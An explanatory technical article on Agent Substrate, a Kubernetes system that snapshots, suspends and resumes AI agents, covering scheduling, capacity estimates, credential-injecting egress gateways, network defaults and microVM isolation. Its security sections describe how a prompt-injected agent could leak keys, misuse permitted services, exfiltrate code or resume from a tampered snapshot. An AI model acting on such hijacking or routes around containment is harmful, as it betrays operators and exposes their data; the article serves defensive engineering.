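An operator first describes a kind of actor in an ActorTemplate, which sets the container image, the memory and processor allotment, any storage volumes, and how much of the actor's state Agent Substrate should save. A separate WorkerPool object sets how many workers to start and whether they isolate actors with gVisor or Kata Containers' microVMs.

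When the operator creates a template, Agent Substrate starts the container once and saves the result as the "golden snapshot". Every new actor starts from that snapshot. If a coding agent needs ten seconds to load its libraries, it can do so once, when the operator creates the template, instead of each time a developer opens a new session.

This means new actors need very few resources. Levan (2026), in *Scaling Actors and Workers With HPA In Agent Substrate*, created six actors from one template. All six began suspended, existing only as records and a shared golden snapshot.

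When actors are copied from a program that has already started, anything the program generated at startup, such as a random seed or session number, may be identical in every actor. Developers should have the program create such values after its first request.

### One request to a sleeping agent

In *Agents that sleep on your own Kubernetes cluster with Agent Substrate*, Baeke (2026) tried version 1.0 on a local cluster made with kind, a tool that runs Kubernetes on a single computer. The agent, a small program built with the LangGraph framework, passed each message to Anthropic's model Claude. The setup had two workers, both using gVisor, and two actors, "blog-1" and "conv-1", each with 512 mebibytes of memory.

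Suppose a message arrives for conv-1 while it is suspended. The steps below combine Baeke's account, Google's, and a more detailed one in Fajobi's *Making Running Optional* (2026), which describes the version current in September.

1. The client sends a web request to Agent Substrate's router, with a header that names the actor.
2. The router finds that the actor is asleep. It holds the request in memory and alerts the controller.
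3. The controller locks the actor's record, so that no other operation can move the actor at the same time, and picks a worker with enough free memory and processor time.
4. A program on the worker's machine fetches the snapshot. A second program, inside the worker pod, has gVisor restore it in a sandbox.
5. Once the worker is ready, the controller marks the actor as running.
6. The router opens an encrypted connection to the worker. A small gateway there checks that the connection comes from the router and passes the request to the actor.
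7. The agent answers, continuing from where it stopped.
8. When the actor is idle again, Agent Substrate saves a new snapshot, clears the assignment and gives the space to another actor.

Kubernetes is not involved in this, because the worker pod is already running. In *Agent Substrate: Advancing Kubernetes for Agents at Scale*, on NVIDIA's blog, Karabulut and Yahud (2026) note that creating a new pod would take seconds, far too long for a sandbox that only has to run a ten-millisecond command.

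Baeke deliberately kept the conversation only in the program's memory, so an agent that still had the conversation after a suspension could only have got it from the snapshot. The project's counter demonstration tests suspension the same way. A small web server keeps a number in memory and adds one for each request, and Fajobi reports that the count continues after the server has been suspended.

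### When no worker has room

If the workers are full, the router can hold a request for a while as it keeps trying to place the actor. It holds only a limited number of requests and rejects any beyond that. This limit is sensible because an unlimited queue would use up the router's memory when many requests arrive at once.

Levan's lab shows what the user experiences when every worker is full. The lab had two workers with one gibibyte of memory each, and each actor needed three quarters of a gibibyte, so a worker could hold only one actor. Levan woke two actors and then sent a request to a third. The request waited and then failed with a timeout error. After Levan suspended the first actor by hand, the third started normally.

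Levan then set up Kubernetes to add workers automatically when actors were waiting. This helps when a rush lasts for minutes, but each new worker is a new pod with the usual startup delay, and requests already waiting may time out before it is ready. An operator who expects sudden rushes has to keep spare workers running and pay for them.

### What a snapshot keeps and where it goes

A template can ask for one of three kinds of snapshot, which differ in what a coding agent would find when it woke up.

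| Level | What the agent gets back | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes | Files in lasting storage, such as a repository kept there | Packages installed elsewhere, running programs, memory |
| Volumes and file system | The above, plus installed packages and other changed files | Running programs, memory |
| Volumes, file system and memory | The above, plus running programs and their unsaved work | Often, connections to other machines |

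The fullest level is the most convenient but produces the largest snapshots, and some agents don't need it. According to kagent's documentation, many agents that run on Agent Substrate through kagent keep their conversation history in a small database on a storage volume. Such an agent can restart its program from scratch without losing that history.

Fajobi explains that Agent Substrate has two commands for storing snapshots. "Pause" keeps the snapshot on the node's own disk, which is quick to read but ties the actor to that machine. "Suspend" copies it to object storage, a service that cloud providers sell for storing large numbers of files, and any suitable worker can restore it from there. Pausing makes sense for an agent that expects an answer within a minute, but one that waits overnight for a reviewer is better off suspended.

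The software supports Google's object storage and any service that works like Amazon's S3. Baeke found only a community add-on for Microsoft's Azure and did not try it. Baeke saved snapshots to RustFS, an S3-compatible store that ran inside the test cluster.

When a snapshot is in object storage, its distance from the worker affects how fast the actor wakes. Solo.io wrote in May that Google planned to have the scheduler prefer machines that already hold an actor's state. This would save time but could send too many actors to a few machines, so the scheduler would have to balance speed against load.

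### Why actor records sit outside Kubernetes

In version 1.0, only the WorkerPool is a Kubernetes object. Actors, templates and the atespaces that group them are records in Agent Substrate's own PostgreSQL database. An operator who lists the cluster's objects with the standard Kubernetes command won't see conv-1 and has to use an extra command, `kubectl ate`.

The two kinds of record change at very different rates. An operator might resize a pool of workers a few times a day, and Kubernetes handles such changes well because it stores the desired state and gradually brings the cluster into line. An actor's state may change every few seconds, and each time a user is waiting for the change to finish. Fajobi notes that the developers' aim is to keep frequent, urgent changes apart from rare ones, and that their reasoning does not depend on one database being faster than etcd.

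The separation also keeps a training run that wakes thousands of actors at once from overloading the Kubernetes API.

Operators also have to secure, back up and monitor a second system, the PostgreSQL database. Kubernetes' access rules and audit logs don't automatically cover records that Kubernetes doesn't hold. If the database is down, suspended agents probably can't resume, even if every worker pod is healthy.

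The developers moved this boundary during 2026. Templates were still Kubernetes objects in July, according to CNCF's *Is a Pod the Right Deployment Unit for an AI Agent?* (2026). That was also true in September, when the other records were stored by default in Redis or Valkey, which are mainly in-memory databases. Guides from those months therefore don't match version 1.0.

### Which waits free a worker

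Google estimates that agents are idle for 90% to 95% of a session, including the time they spend waiting for the model. But in Google's description of the request cycle, Agent Substrate saves the actor "when the turn finishes". A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and the agent's reply. A coding agent may call the model dozens of times in one turn, and if it sleeps only at the end, it stays on the worker while it waits for each call.

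Suspending agents only between turns can free far less capacity than suspending them during every wait. In a hypothetical hour, a coding agent runs commands for 4 minutes, waits for the model for 26 and waits for its user for 30. It is idle for 56 of the 60 minutes, or 93%, which is within Google's range. If Agent Substrate suspends it only between turns, the agent occupies a worker for 30 minutes. The operator can then run two such agents per worker, compared with 15 if Agent Substrate suspended them during every wait.

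Agent Substrate can also suspend an actor at other times. In a KubeCon interview that Anthony reported, Google engineer Benjamin Elder said that idle agents include those waiting on a model call, and that the system moves them out of memory. Ibryam (2026) writes in *Where Kubernetes falls short for AI agents* that the application decides when suspending is safe. In one of the project's early demonstrations, an agent suspended itself.

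Levan's lab fits Ibryam's account. The first two actors stayed on their workers after answering their requests, until Levan suspended one, so answering a request evidently did not trigger suspension in that setup. Operators who expect idle agents to be suspended automatically should check what triggers suspension, because an agent that is never suspended costs as much as one in its own pod.

Suspending an agent during a model call is harder than suspending it between turns, because the model's reply may arrive while the agent is suspended, and the connection it should arrive on may be gone. Suspending is also not worthwhile for short waits. If saving and restoring an actor took one second in total, suspending it during a three-second model call would free the worker for at most two seconds and require writing and reading a whole snapshot.

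NVIDIA is working on this with Dynamo, its software for running models across many processors. Dynamo estimates how soon the model will begin to answer, and Agent Substrate can use the estimate to decide whether to keep the actor in place, suspend it, or wake it shortly before the reply is complete. This requires the operator to run the model as well as the agents, so a company that buys access to someone else's model would usually not have the estimate.

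### One active actor per worker, or several

Sources disagree about how many actors can run on a worker at once. Agent Substrate's home page shows eight workers and says that each "hosts 1 active actor". In September, Fajobi described a controller that looked for an idle worker and assigned one actor to it. But in Levan's October lab, the list of workers showed "1/1000" under actors, and Levan wrote that several actors would share a worker if it had enough memory for them. Baeke also found that workers in version 1.0 take actors until their processor time and memory run out.

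Most likely, the design changed and the demonstration on the home page is older. The developers had been considering a similar change since June, when Hockin (2026) told the project's mailing list, in *Apologies for the confusion around atelet/ateom topics this week*, that they were exploring a different way of mapping actors and workers to pods and machines. Baeke's account is the best evidence for version 1.0, because Baeke was running that version. Each actor still has its own sandbox, even when it shares a worker.

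Sharing makes "actors per pod" a poor measure of density. An operator could replace eight small workers with one large one and increase the ratio eightfold without saving any memory. The useful measure is how much memory and processor time a given number of agents need.

Sharing also reduces the resources that some actors hold while they wait. In Levan's lab, the actors reserved memory but no processor time. While an actor on such a worker waits for the model, it keeps its memory, but its neighbours can use the processor.

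### How many agents fit on eight workers

Agent Substrate's best-known demonstration puts about 250 actors on 8 workers, or about 31 per worker. The demonstration dates from May 2026, so this calculation assumes that each worker runs one actor at a time. At most 8 of the 250 can then run at once while the rest are suspended, so on average the actors must be idle at least 96.8% of the time.

Google's figure for the share of time that agents in a session are idle is lower. If 250 agents were idle 95% of the time, an average of 12.5 would need to run at any moment. If they were idle 90% of the time, the average would be 25. Eight workers could not handle either load, even if the operator freed each worker whenever its agent was waiting.

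Users would notice the delay. Suppose each piece of work takes ten seconds and agents are idle 90% of the time, so each agent normally has work every 100 seconds. Eight workers can complete 0.8 pieces of work a second, so 250 agents taking turns would each get a worker only every 312 seconds. Work and normal idle time account for 100 of those seconds, and the agent spends the other 212 in a queue. At 95% idle, it would queue for about 112 seconds. Many requests would probably time out before a worker was free.

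The demonstration's ratio of 31 agents to one worker is still realistic for a company's registered agents, most of which are not in use at a given time, but it is too high for sessions in progress. If 250 employees each have an agent and use it for two hours of an eight-hour day, about 62 agents are in a session at a time. If those agents are idle 90% of the time, about six would be running on average, and eight workers would usually be enough.

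At the demonstration's ratio, 10,000 sessions in progress would have only 320 workers for their 500 to 1,000 active agents.

Operators also need spare capacity for peaks. If agents became active independently of one another, the number active at once would rarely rise far above its average. For 10,000 agents that are idle 90% of the time, the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 30. Three standard deviations above the average is 1,090, so 9% spare capacity would nearly always be enough. Larger pools are more efficient because they need proportionally less spare capacity. With only 250 agents, the average is 25 and three standard deviations above it is 39, which is 57% more.

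People do not act independently, however. Many start work at the same hour, and a failed build can wake every agent waiting for it. If such a peak doubled the number of active agents, 10,000 sessions would need 1,000 to 2,000 workers, or one for every 5 to 10 sessions. Without the peak, each worker could serve roughly 9 to 18 sessions.

At 512 mebibytes per agent, as in Baeke's test, keeping all 10,000 agents running would take about 5,000 gibibytes of memory. Running 2,000 at the peak, the cautious estimate, would take about 1,000 gibibytes, saving 80%, provided that the operator can reclaim nearly all the time agents spend waiting. If agents stay on their workers during model calls, as in the example of the 60-minute session, half of them would be on workers at any moment, and the saving would fall to 50% before allowing for any peak.

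### The claimed speed and density

Nearly all the published figures come from Google, the project or companies that sell products based on it. Agent Substrate's home page is the main source. CNCF's *Introducing Agent Substrate* (2026), the summary of a KubeCon talk, repeats the higher of the two density figures. Kagent's *Secure platform for managing AI agents on Kubernetes* advertises the shortest time to wake an agent.

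| Claim | Source | Baseline and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents resume in under 500 milliseconds | Google, Agent Substrate | Google compares this with cold starts of over 20 seconds; neither gives a snapshot size |
| Agents wake in as little as 150 milliseconds | kagent | A best case, with no typical time |
| Over 500 "suspend and resume activations" a second | Agent Substrate | No number of machines or snapshot size |
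| 10 times the density | Agent Substrate, Karabulut and Yahud | Compared with standard containers; no workload given |
| Over 30 times "oversubscription" | README of May 2026, CNCF | About 250 registered actors on 8 pods in a demonstration |

The two density figures measure different things. The figure of 30 is the number of actors per pod in one demonstration, where most of the actors were asleep. The figure of 10 is a comparison with ordinary containers, and it is consistent with Google's idle estimate if demand from the agents does not peak at the same time. The figure of 10 is better for planning, though operators would still need to measure how long their own agents sit idle.

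A small agent could plausibly resume in half a second. A large one may take longer, depending on the storage, the snapshot and what counts as "resumed". gVisor can start a program before all its memory has loaded, so an agent might accept a request within half a second and then run slowly while the rest loads.

Google's 20-second baseline also makes the result look better than it should. Pod Snapshots on GKE is a fairer comparison. It takes seconds, so the gain matters mainly in the middle of a conversation.

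If each activation is one agent waking up, 500 a second is enough for 30,000 agents that each wake once a minute, or 1.8 million that each wake once an hour. If the project counts suspends and resumes as separate activations, those numbers halve. Storage speed could set a lower limit. With 100-megabyte snapshots, 500 resumes a second would require reading 50 gigabytes a second, and the matching suspends would require writing about as much.

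Some of the more ambitious numbers in articles about the project are goals. Fajobi lists three: waking 95% of actors within 100 milliseconds, handling 1,000 wakeups a second and holding a billion actors in one cluster. The demonstrations show that the method works, as Fajobi observes, but not that it works at that scale.

### Version 1.0 in use

The project developed quickly. In May, its README said it was in "VERY early development" and not ready for production. In September, Fajobi said the unfinished work still included the control plane's reliability, the automatic scaling of workers and the storage design. Version 1.0 was out by early November. Google says the project spent the months before that release adding core features and stabilising the interfaces.

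Agent Substrate seems fairly easy to install. In *Run Agent Substrate on your own hardware with Omni*, Garrison (2026) set up version 1.0.0 on three machines from a single template, and the system was running a couple of minutes after Kubernetes started. The installation included the database and snapshot storage and needed no cloud service. Garrison works for Sidero Labs, which sells the software used for the setup.

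Garrison also had to relax the cluster's default security policy. The program that manages snapshots on each machine and the workers that use gVisor need access to the host's files and extra privileges, which the policy forbids. Operators should keep other software out of the namespaces where they relax the policy. Agent Substrate also needs Kubernetes 1.37 or later, so operators who upgrade their clusters slowly can't use it.

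Baeke doesn't use Agent Substrate in production and considers it "a bit early" for most of the firm's customers. Most of them would also rather buy a managed service on Azure, where Microsoft offers microVMs that a customer can suspend and resume with their disks. These customers would avoid running a second control plane, but their agents would depend on one cloud provider.

### What can go wrong

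An agent's environment can change while it is suspended. A program that starts afresh opens new connections and rereads its settings, but a restored program continues with the ones it had before. For example, a coding agent that was connected to a database when it was suspended may no longer be connected when it resumes.

Fajobi also mentions timers, credentials and external leases (temporary rights that another system grants). Problems with these can be harder to notice than broken connections, which tend to fail visibly. For example, a coding agent might reserve a shared test server for an hour, be suspended, and resume the next morning. Its memory would still show the reservation as valid, though another agent may be using the server. Developers can avoid this by having the agent recheck its timers, credentials and leases each time it resumes, but most existing agents were written for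 machines that don't stop.

A suspended agent also does no work in the background. If it started a long test run before its turn ended, suspension freezes the tests too. A reminder that the agent set for itself won't go off either. Agent Substrate wakes an actor when a request arrives, so something outside the actor has to send a request when the reminder is due.

Large memory images slow down every wakeup. A coding agent that has loaded a big index of its repository might hold four gigabytes in memory. Transferring that much over a ten-gigabit-per-second link takes more than three seconds, even if no other actor uses the link. Loading the memory in the background hides part of the delay, but not if the agent needs the index for its first answer. It might work better to keep the index in a file instead of in memory, or to pause the actor on the machine it is already on.

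An agent keeps its place in the pool for as long as it is working, so several that never stop could fill a small pool and leave hundreds of others waiting. Fajobi regards fairness as one of the open problems. Until the scheduler deals with it, operators can put heavy users in a separate pool.

A suspend or resume can also fail halfway, for example because a machine crashes after saving the snapshot but before the controller has recorded it. When the command was repeated, the version that Fajobi examined checked which steps were complete and continued from there. That protects the records, but it can't repair a damaged snapshot or make one run on a processor that lacks the features the program was using. In those cases, the remaining option is to start the actor from its template, without the memory it had.

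Crashes while an actor is running are simpler and probably more common. Agent Substrate saves an actor's state when it suspends the actor, so if the worker's machine fails near the end of a two-hour task, the last snapshot may be nearly two hours old. A coding agent that regularly pushes its changes to the repository would lose much less work.

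## How Agent Substrate limits an agent's network access and credentials

gVisor protects the host but leaves an agent's network connections and passwords to the operator. A hijacked agent can misuse both to steal data without attacking the kernel at all.

Agents often hold such secrets. According to Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, when the company's agent, Hermes, runs in a Docker sandbox, the sandbox normally contains the real keys for its model providers. The keys are in configuration files or in environment variables, which are settings that programs can read. An agent tricked by a prompt injection can print the keys and send them out of the sandbox.

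Microsoft had to weigh this risk for Azure SRE Agent, an agent that helps keep cloud systems running. Jaloza (2026) writes in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that human review makes such an agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials (ones it always has) preserve its autonomy but increase the risk. Microsoft moved control out of the model and into the software around it. Agent Substrate does the same by blocking network access until the operator allows it and keeping real keys outside the sandbox.

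### What an actor can reach by default

Agent Substrate starts each actor in its own network namespace, which gives it a separate view of the network. The project's home page lists these defaults:

| Connection | Default | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| From outside to an actor | Blocked | Calls that authenticate at the router |
| From an actor to the internet or company systems | Blocked | Calls that an egress policy allows |
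| From one actor directly to another | Blocked | None listed |
| From an actor to the control plane | Blocked | None listed |

The last rule matters because the control plane can create, suspend and wake actors. A hijacked agent that could send it commands might wake other agents or start a new one with looser network rules. The rule also stops an agent from suspending itself, as one did in an early demonstration, unless the operator provides a way.

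These defaults are stricter than Agent Sandbox's defaults, which let an agent reach the public internet. They also make Agent Substrate less convenient at first, because a new coding agent can't clone its repository or call its model until somebody writes a policy that allows it. These details come from the project's own description of its software, but an operator can quickly check the main claim by trying to open a connection from a test actor.

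### An identity that moves with the actor

Kubernetes attaches access rules to pods, network services or the accounts that programs run under. This works badly when actors move between pods. If a coding agent and a payroll agent used the same worker at different times of day, a rule for that worker would have to allow everything either agent needs, so the coding agent could reach the payroll database. In July, CNCF published a post on whether an agent's identity should depend on its template, namespace, tenant and version, regardless of which worker it is on.

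Agent Substrate gives each actor its own identity certificate, using the open standard SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) explains that these certificates are short-lived and contain the program's name written as an address, such as one ending in "service/agent-service".

A certificate works because an authority that both sides trust has signed it. The signature ties its owner's name to a public key, and only the owner should have the matching private key. To prove its identity, the owner uses the private key in a calculation that the other side can check with the public key. Being inside the company's network doesn't count as proof of identity, since an attacker may be there too.

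Anthony reports from an interview with Google's Benjamin Elder that all traffic passes through a layer that applies policy based on each agent's identity. An operator could therefore let coding agents reach the model provider and the company's repository, and let the payroll agent reach only its database. These rules would apply whichever worker an agent runs on. The identities could also help an investigator trace a call to the agent that made it, even after that agent had moved between pods several times.

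Agent Substrate can also issue JSON Web Tokens, which are short signed statements of identity that fit into a web request. An outside service that trusts the issuer can accept a token instead of a password, which is called federation. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* lists federation among SPIFFE's benefits because it lets two systems establish trust without exchanging secret keys.

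The tokens federate only with services that support federation, so Agent Substrate's claim that they federate with "every cloud provider and external service" is too broad. Many services accept only a fixed API key (a long password for programs), which somebody has to store.

An actor's identity certificate is a credential, although the project advertises that actors have "no credentials". If the certificate's private key is inside the sandbox, a hijacked agent could copy the key and might be able to impersonate the actor until the certificate expires. The home page doesn't specify where Agent Substrate keeps the key. The certificate's short lifetime limits the damage in either case.

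### One call to Claude

For services that need a fixed key, Agent Substrate adds the key after the request has left the sandbox. The steps below show how this works for Baeke's test agent, which passes messages to Claude. They combine Baeke's configuration with the project's description of the egress gateway, the checkpoint for outgoing traffic.

1. The agent prepares a request to Anthropic, with the word "placeholder" where the API key belongs.
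2. The request leaves the sandbox and arrives at the egress gateway.
3. The gateway answers in Anthropic's place and presents its own certificate, which the agent accepts.
4. The gateway decrypts the request, identifies the actor and checks whether an egress policy allows the call. If none does, the gateway refuses it.
5. The gateway gets the real key from a secret store, a separate system for keeping passwords, and substitutes it for the placeholder.
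6. The gateway encrypts the request again and sends it to Anthropic over a second connection.
7. Anthropic's reply returns to the agent through the gateway.

The placeholder is there because many software libraries crash on startup if they have no key, as *proxy agents* (2026), a blog post about a similar system, explains. Baeke's placeholder is an ordinary word that any agent could use, so the gateway must choose which key to add based on the actor and the destination.

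Hermes uses a different kind of placeholder, a token that works only behind its own proxy. In both systems, someone who steals the placeholder can't use it from another computer.

A gateway can also make keys easier to change. The gateway at E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, looks up the secret's current value for each request, according to E2B's documentation. If Agent Substrate's gateway does the same, an operator can replace a key while hundreds of agents are asleep, and each will use the new one after it wakes. If an agent held the key in its own memory instead, it would wake with the old one and its next call would fail.

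### Why the agent has to trust the gateway's certificate

Web traffic normally uses an encryption method called TLS, which also protects against impostors. Before a program sends anything to Anthropic, it checks that the other side has a certificate for Anthropic's address, signed by an authority the program is set to trust. The gateway would fail this check because it is impersonating Anthropic, though with the operator's permission. The agent would then report an error instead of sending the request.

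Agent Substrate therefore puts a file in the actor that identifies the gateway's signing authority. Baeke's program loads this file and configures the Anthropic library to check certificates against it. A Python program that loads a file this way trusts only the authorities in it. Unless the file also includes the public authorities, the agent could not connect directly to Anthropic even if the network allowed it.

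Baeke's agent needed only a few lines of code for this because it makes only one kind of call. A coding agent also runs Git, package managers and the project's own tests. Some of these keep their own lists of trusted certificate authorities, and an operator may have to configure each one. Programs that accept only one specific certificate for a service won't work through the gateway unless the operator exempts them from decryption.

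Without decryption, the gateway could not insert the key and could only allow or block a whole site. Encryption hides a request's path and method, according to the *http egress proxy* page of Permit.io, a security company that sells a comparable product. The path identifies what the request is about, such as a particular repository, and the method indicates whether the request reads or changes something.

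A firewall, which filters connections by address, has the same limitation. *proxy agents* gives the example of pushing code to a public repository or a private one, which a firewall can't tell apart. Operators still need something like a firewall to stop agents from bypassing the gateway, and Agent Substrate's default block on outgoing traffic does this.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

In Anthony's report, Elder gives the design's principle as "Don't let the agent touch the credentials." The design protects the key well against theft because an attacker who controls the agent, or even gVisor's Sentry, can search the whole sandbox and find only the placeholder.

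But the attacker can use the key without having it. The gateway adds it to any request that the policy allows, whether the developer or a hostile comment in the repository prompted the request. A hijacked agent could run up a large bill with the model provider, or delete branches of a repository that it is allowed to edit. The documentation for OpenClaw, another agent with a similar gateway, says that placeholders do not "prevent misuse of an authorized service" or protect other private information the agent has.

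Private data can also leave through a permitted service. If the policy lets a coding agent use a code-hosting site where anyone can open an account, a hijacked agent might post the company's code in a public project there. A policy that checks only the site's name would allow this. A rule that allowed changes only to the company's own repository would stop it.

Replacing keys also gives some protection here. An attacker might give the agent a key for the attacker's own account on a permitted service and have it upload files there. If the gateway always overwrites the key in the request, the files go to the operator's account instead. Replacing keys doesn't help with services where people can post without a key or share files publicly.

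A permitted service can also send the real key back to the agent, as OpenClaw's documentation warns. Some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages or offer test pages that display everything they receive. Permit.io's gateway removes the key from replies before passing them on, but Agent Substrate's home page doesn't mention such a step. The simplest precaution is to give each key only the permissions the agent needs, which limits the harm from misuse or a leak.

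These limits therefore depend heavily on the rules that operators write, and those rules are harder to write for a coding agent than for most programs. An agent that answers questions about invoices may need only two or three services, while a coding agent may need several package registries, documentation sites and the servers that the project's tests contact. Nobody can list all of these in advance. An operator who tires of failed builds may allow whole domains, and strangers will be able to receive data through some of them.

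Operators can make mistakes even in short policies. E2B's settings for adding a key to requests are separate from its settings for allowing or blocking destinations, so an operator could add a key and forget to restrict where requests can go. E2B also reminds customers to choose trusted hosts, because the host receives the real key. Agent Substrate's closed default makes the first mistake less likely, but an operator can still send a key to the wrong host.

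Limiting the number of requests an agent can make would help reduce the cost of misuse. Permit.io's gateway checks how many requests an agent has made to each host before it forwards another. An operator of Agent Substrate could get some of the same protection from a spending limit at the model provider, but the provider would probably apply it to the whole account, so one hijacked agent could use up the budget for all the others.

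### The gateway as a target

When an agent makes a call, Agent Substrate keeps the credential at the gateway, which makes the gateway a much more attractive target than any one agent. Posta (2026), in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, treats the question of where the credential should be as more basic than sandboxing or network rules.

An attacker who took over the gateway could probably obtain every key it is allowed to fetch from the secret store. The attacker could also read the traffic the gateway decrypts, including prompts, source code and the model's answers. An attacker who also got the private key of the gateway's signing authority could impersonate any website to the agents that trust that authority.

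Still, this is usually a good trade. The gateway runs a fixed program that its developers can review, while an agent runs code that nobody has read. One gateway is also easier to protect than keys in thousands of sandboxes. But a successful attack on the gateway would be far worse than the loss of one agent's keys, so operators should limit which secrets the gateway can fetch and keep the contents of requests out of its logs.

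If the gateway stops working, agents can't call their models, even if every worker is healthy. To let agents bypass it, an operator would have to put the real keys back into the sandboxes.

Outside researchers have had little time to look for flaws in the gateway. They also had less financial incentive than with some other Google software because, according to the project's README in August, Agent Substrate was not eligible for Google's rewards for reporting vulnerabilities in its open-source software.

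The gateway protects keys from a program that stays in its sandbox. But a program that escaped and took over the worker's machine might be able to send requests as any actor running there, and the gateway would add those actors' keys to those requests.

### What a snapshot may contain

Keeping keys out of the sandbox also keeps them out of snapshots, which can include the agent's whole memory. Baeke's program sets up its connection to Anthropic when it starts, using the word "placeholder" instead of a real key. A real key would have gone into the golden snapshot and from there into every new actor, and Agent Substrate would have saved another copy each time it suspended one.

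Other secrets can still end up in a snapshot. Baeke's agent keeps its conversation in memory, so the snapshot includes anything a user has typed, such as a password pasted into a message. A coding agent's snapshot contains the company's source code and perhaps customer records the agent used to reproduce a bug. A snapshot may also include data the program no longer needs, because programs often free memory without erasing it.

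Agent Substrate erases an actor's local state from a worker between runs, according to its home page, which should keep the next actor on that worker from finding it. Snapshots of paused actors can't be erased this way because they have to stay on the machine's disk until the actors resume. A program that escaped onto that machine might be able to read them.

The snapshots in object storage need their own protection. The home page does not mention encrypting them or restricting who can read them. Google's and Amazon's storage services encrypt files by default but decrypt them for any account with read permission, so the encryption protects against a stolen disk but not against an employee or program with too much access. Baeke stored snapshots inside the test cluster, so their safety depended on how that cluster was set up.

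An attacker who could change snapshots might do more damage than one who could only read them. They could alter a saved program so that the agent resumes with new instructions but the same identity and network rights. A gVisor snapshot also includes the state of the Sentry, the sandbox's kernel, so a tampered snapshot might compromise the kernel too, though the host's system-call filter would still apply.

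Before storing sensitive work in snapshots, an operator should find out whether Agent Substrate checks that a snapshot is unchanged before restoring it. The threat model listed in the README would be a good place to start, since it covers the project's assumptions and known risks. The operator should also give each part of Agent Substrate only the read or write access to snapshots that it needs, and delete snapshots once nobody needs the agent. Otherwise, a password that a user pasted into a conversation could stay in storage long after the conversation ended.

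## Other ways to isolate agents, from microVMs to OpenShell

Agent Substrate's operators can set a pool of workers to use Kata Containers' microVMs instead of gVisor, so that each actor gets a real Linux kernel rather than an imitation. Amazon and Microsoft also launched their own microVM services for agents in 2026, and NVIDIA gave the CNCF a project that relies mainly on policy.

### How a microVM works

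A microVM runs a complete Linux kernel, the guest kernel. An ordinary program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, sets up the microVM's memory and imitates its few devices. KVM, the part of the host kernel that supports virtual machines, switches the processor in and out of the guest. Suppose a coding agent in a microVM runs a test that saves a file:

1. The test makes a system call. The processor passes it directly to the guest kernel, without involving the host.
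2. The guest kernel records the change in its own memory, and the test continues.
3. When the guest kernel is ready to store the data, it writes a request into shared memory and signals its virtual disk.
4. The signal makes the processor leave the guest and return control to KVM, which alerts the monitor.
5. The monitor checks the request and asks the host kernel to write the data to the file that serves as the microVM's disk.

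The processor also keeps the guest out of other programs' memory. It translates every address the guest uses through a table that KVM controls, and this table covers only the microVM's own memory. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still can't edit the table.

In a microVM, the guest kernel handles most system calls, so a program that makes many small calls usually slows down less than it would in gVisor.

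### Firecracker and Kata Containers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Firecracker, an open-source monitor, for its Lambda service, which runs short programs for customers. Firecracker imitates only five devices by the project's count, while older monitors can imitate dozens, including floppy drives. This leaves much less code for an attacker to exploit with malformed requests. Northflank, a hosting company, counts six devices: a network card, a disk, a memory balloon, a channel to the host, a serial console and a minimal keyboard controller. The project may have added the balloon after its first count.

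According to its website, Firecracker boots a microVM in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 mebibytes of memory. Google Cloud's figures for microVM pods on GKE are much higher, at one to two seconds and 130 mebibytes. Firecracker's memory figure probably covers only the monitor, not the guest kernel, while Google's covers a whole pod. People running Kubernetes are likely to see figures closer to Google's.

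Kata Containers connects microVMs to Kubernetes. It boots one microVM for each pod, and a small helper program inside starts the pod's containers. Kata can use several monitors, including Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor. Both are written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, but Cloud Hypervisor has more features. For example, it can give a guest direct access to a graphics processor, a feature Firecracker's developers left out to keep their monitor small. Northflank, which sells sandboxes with graphics processors and so gains from the comparison, points out that sandbox companies that use Firecracker, such as E2B and Vercel, can't offer this access.

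Large companies have used Kata for some time. The Stack reports that Microsoft uses it to isolate pods on Azure's hosted Kubernetes service, and that IBM uses it for a browser-based command line and for customers' software builds.

### Why many engineers trust microVMs more

*The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, a post by the microVM hosting company Unikraft, is subtitled "The Only Isolation Primitive That Actually Isolates". The subtitle overstates the case, but the post raises the useful question of what a program shares with its neighbours. Programs in ordinary containers share the whole host kernel, while programs in microVMs share only the layers below the guest kernel. They can reach those layers only through a few simulated devices and the processor events that KVM handles. An attacker who controls gVisor's Sentry can still make several dozen kinds of system call to the host.

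A microVM's guest kernel is easier to take over than the Sentry because it is ordinary Linux, written mostly in C, and has many of the flaws that gVisor avoids. A microVM therefore relies more on its outer boundary, while gVisor spreads its protection more evenly across two layers. Engineers who prefer microVMs are betting that a small monitor and KVM are easier to get right than the Sentry, its helper and the system calls they need.

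Isolation still depends on the host kernel, because KVM is part of it and the monitor runs on it. In 2026, researchers found flaws at this level that let programs in virtual machines reach the host.

### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

*AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) reports that AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on 9 November 2026, four days after Google's announcement. The feature works with Amazon's hosted Kubernetes service, its own container service and programs on ordinary rented machines (which AWS calls instances). InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that on Kubernetes, an operator turns the feature on by changing one field in a pod's settings, and the pod then runs in its own Firecracker microVM.

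An AWS instance is usually a virtual machine already, so a microVM inside it would normally be nested inside another virtual machine. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) explains that Nitro Sandboxes avoids this by running each sandbox alongside the customer's instance, which gives up some of its processor time and memory. Amazon's Nitro hypervisor runs underneath both and keeps them apart, so an attacker who took over the sandbox's kernel would have to get past the hypervisor to reach even the customer's own instance.

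AWS has kept the hypervisor small. Mark Ryland, its director of security, told Vaughan-Nichols's publisher that the hypervisor only divides up the processor and memory, while separate computers in the same enclosure handle networking and storage. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes work on formally verifying the hypervisor, which means proving mathematically that its code meets a specification. Vaughan-Nichols concludes from Nitro's nine years in production that customers can trust the new feature. But that record covers whole instances, and the software that divides an instance into sandboxes is new.

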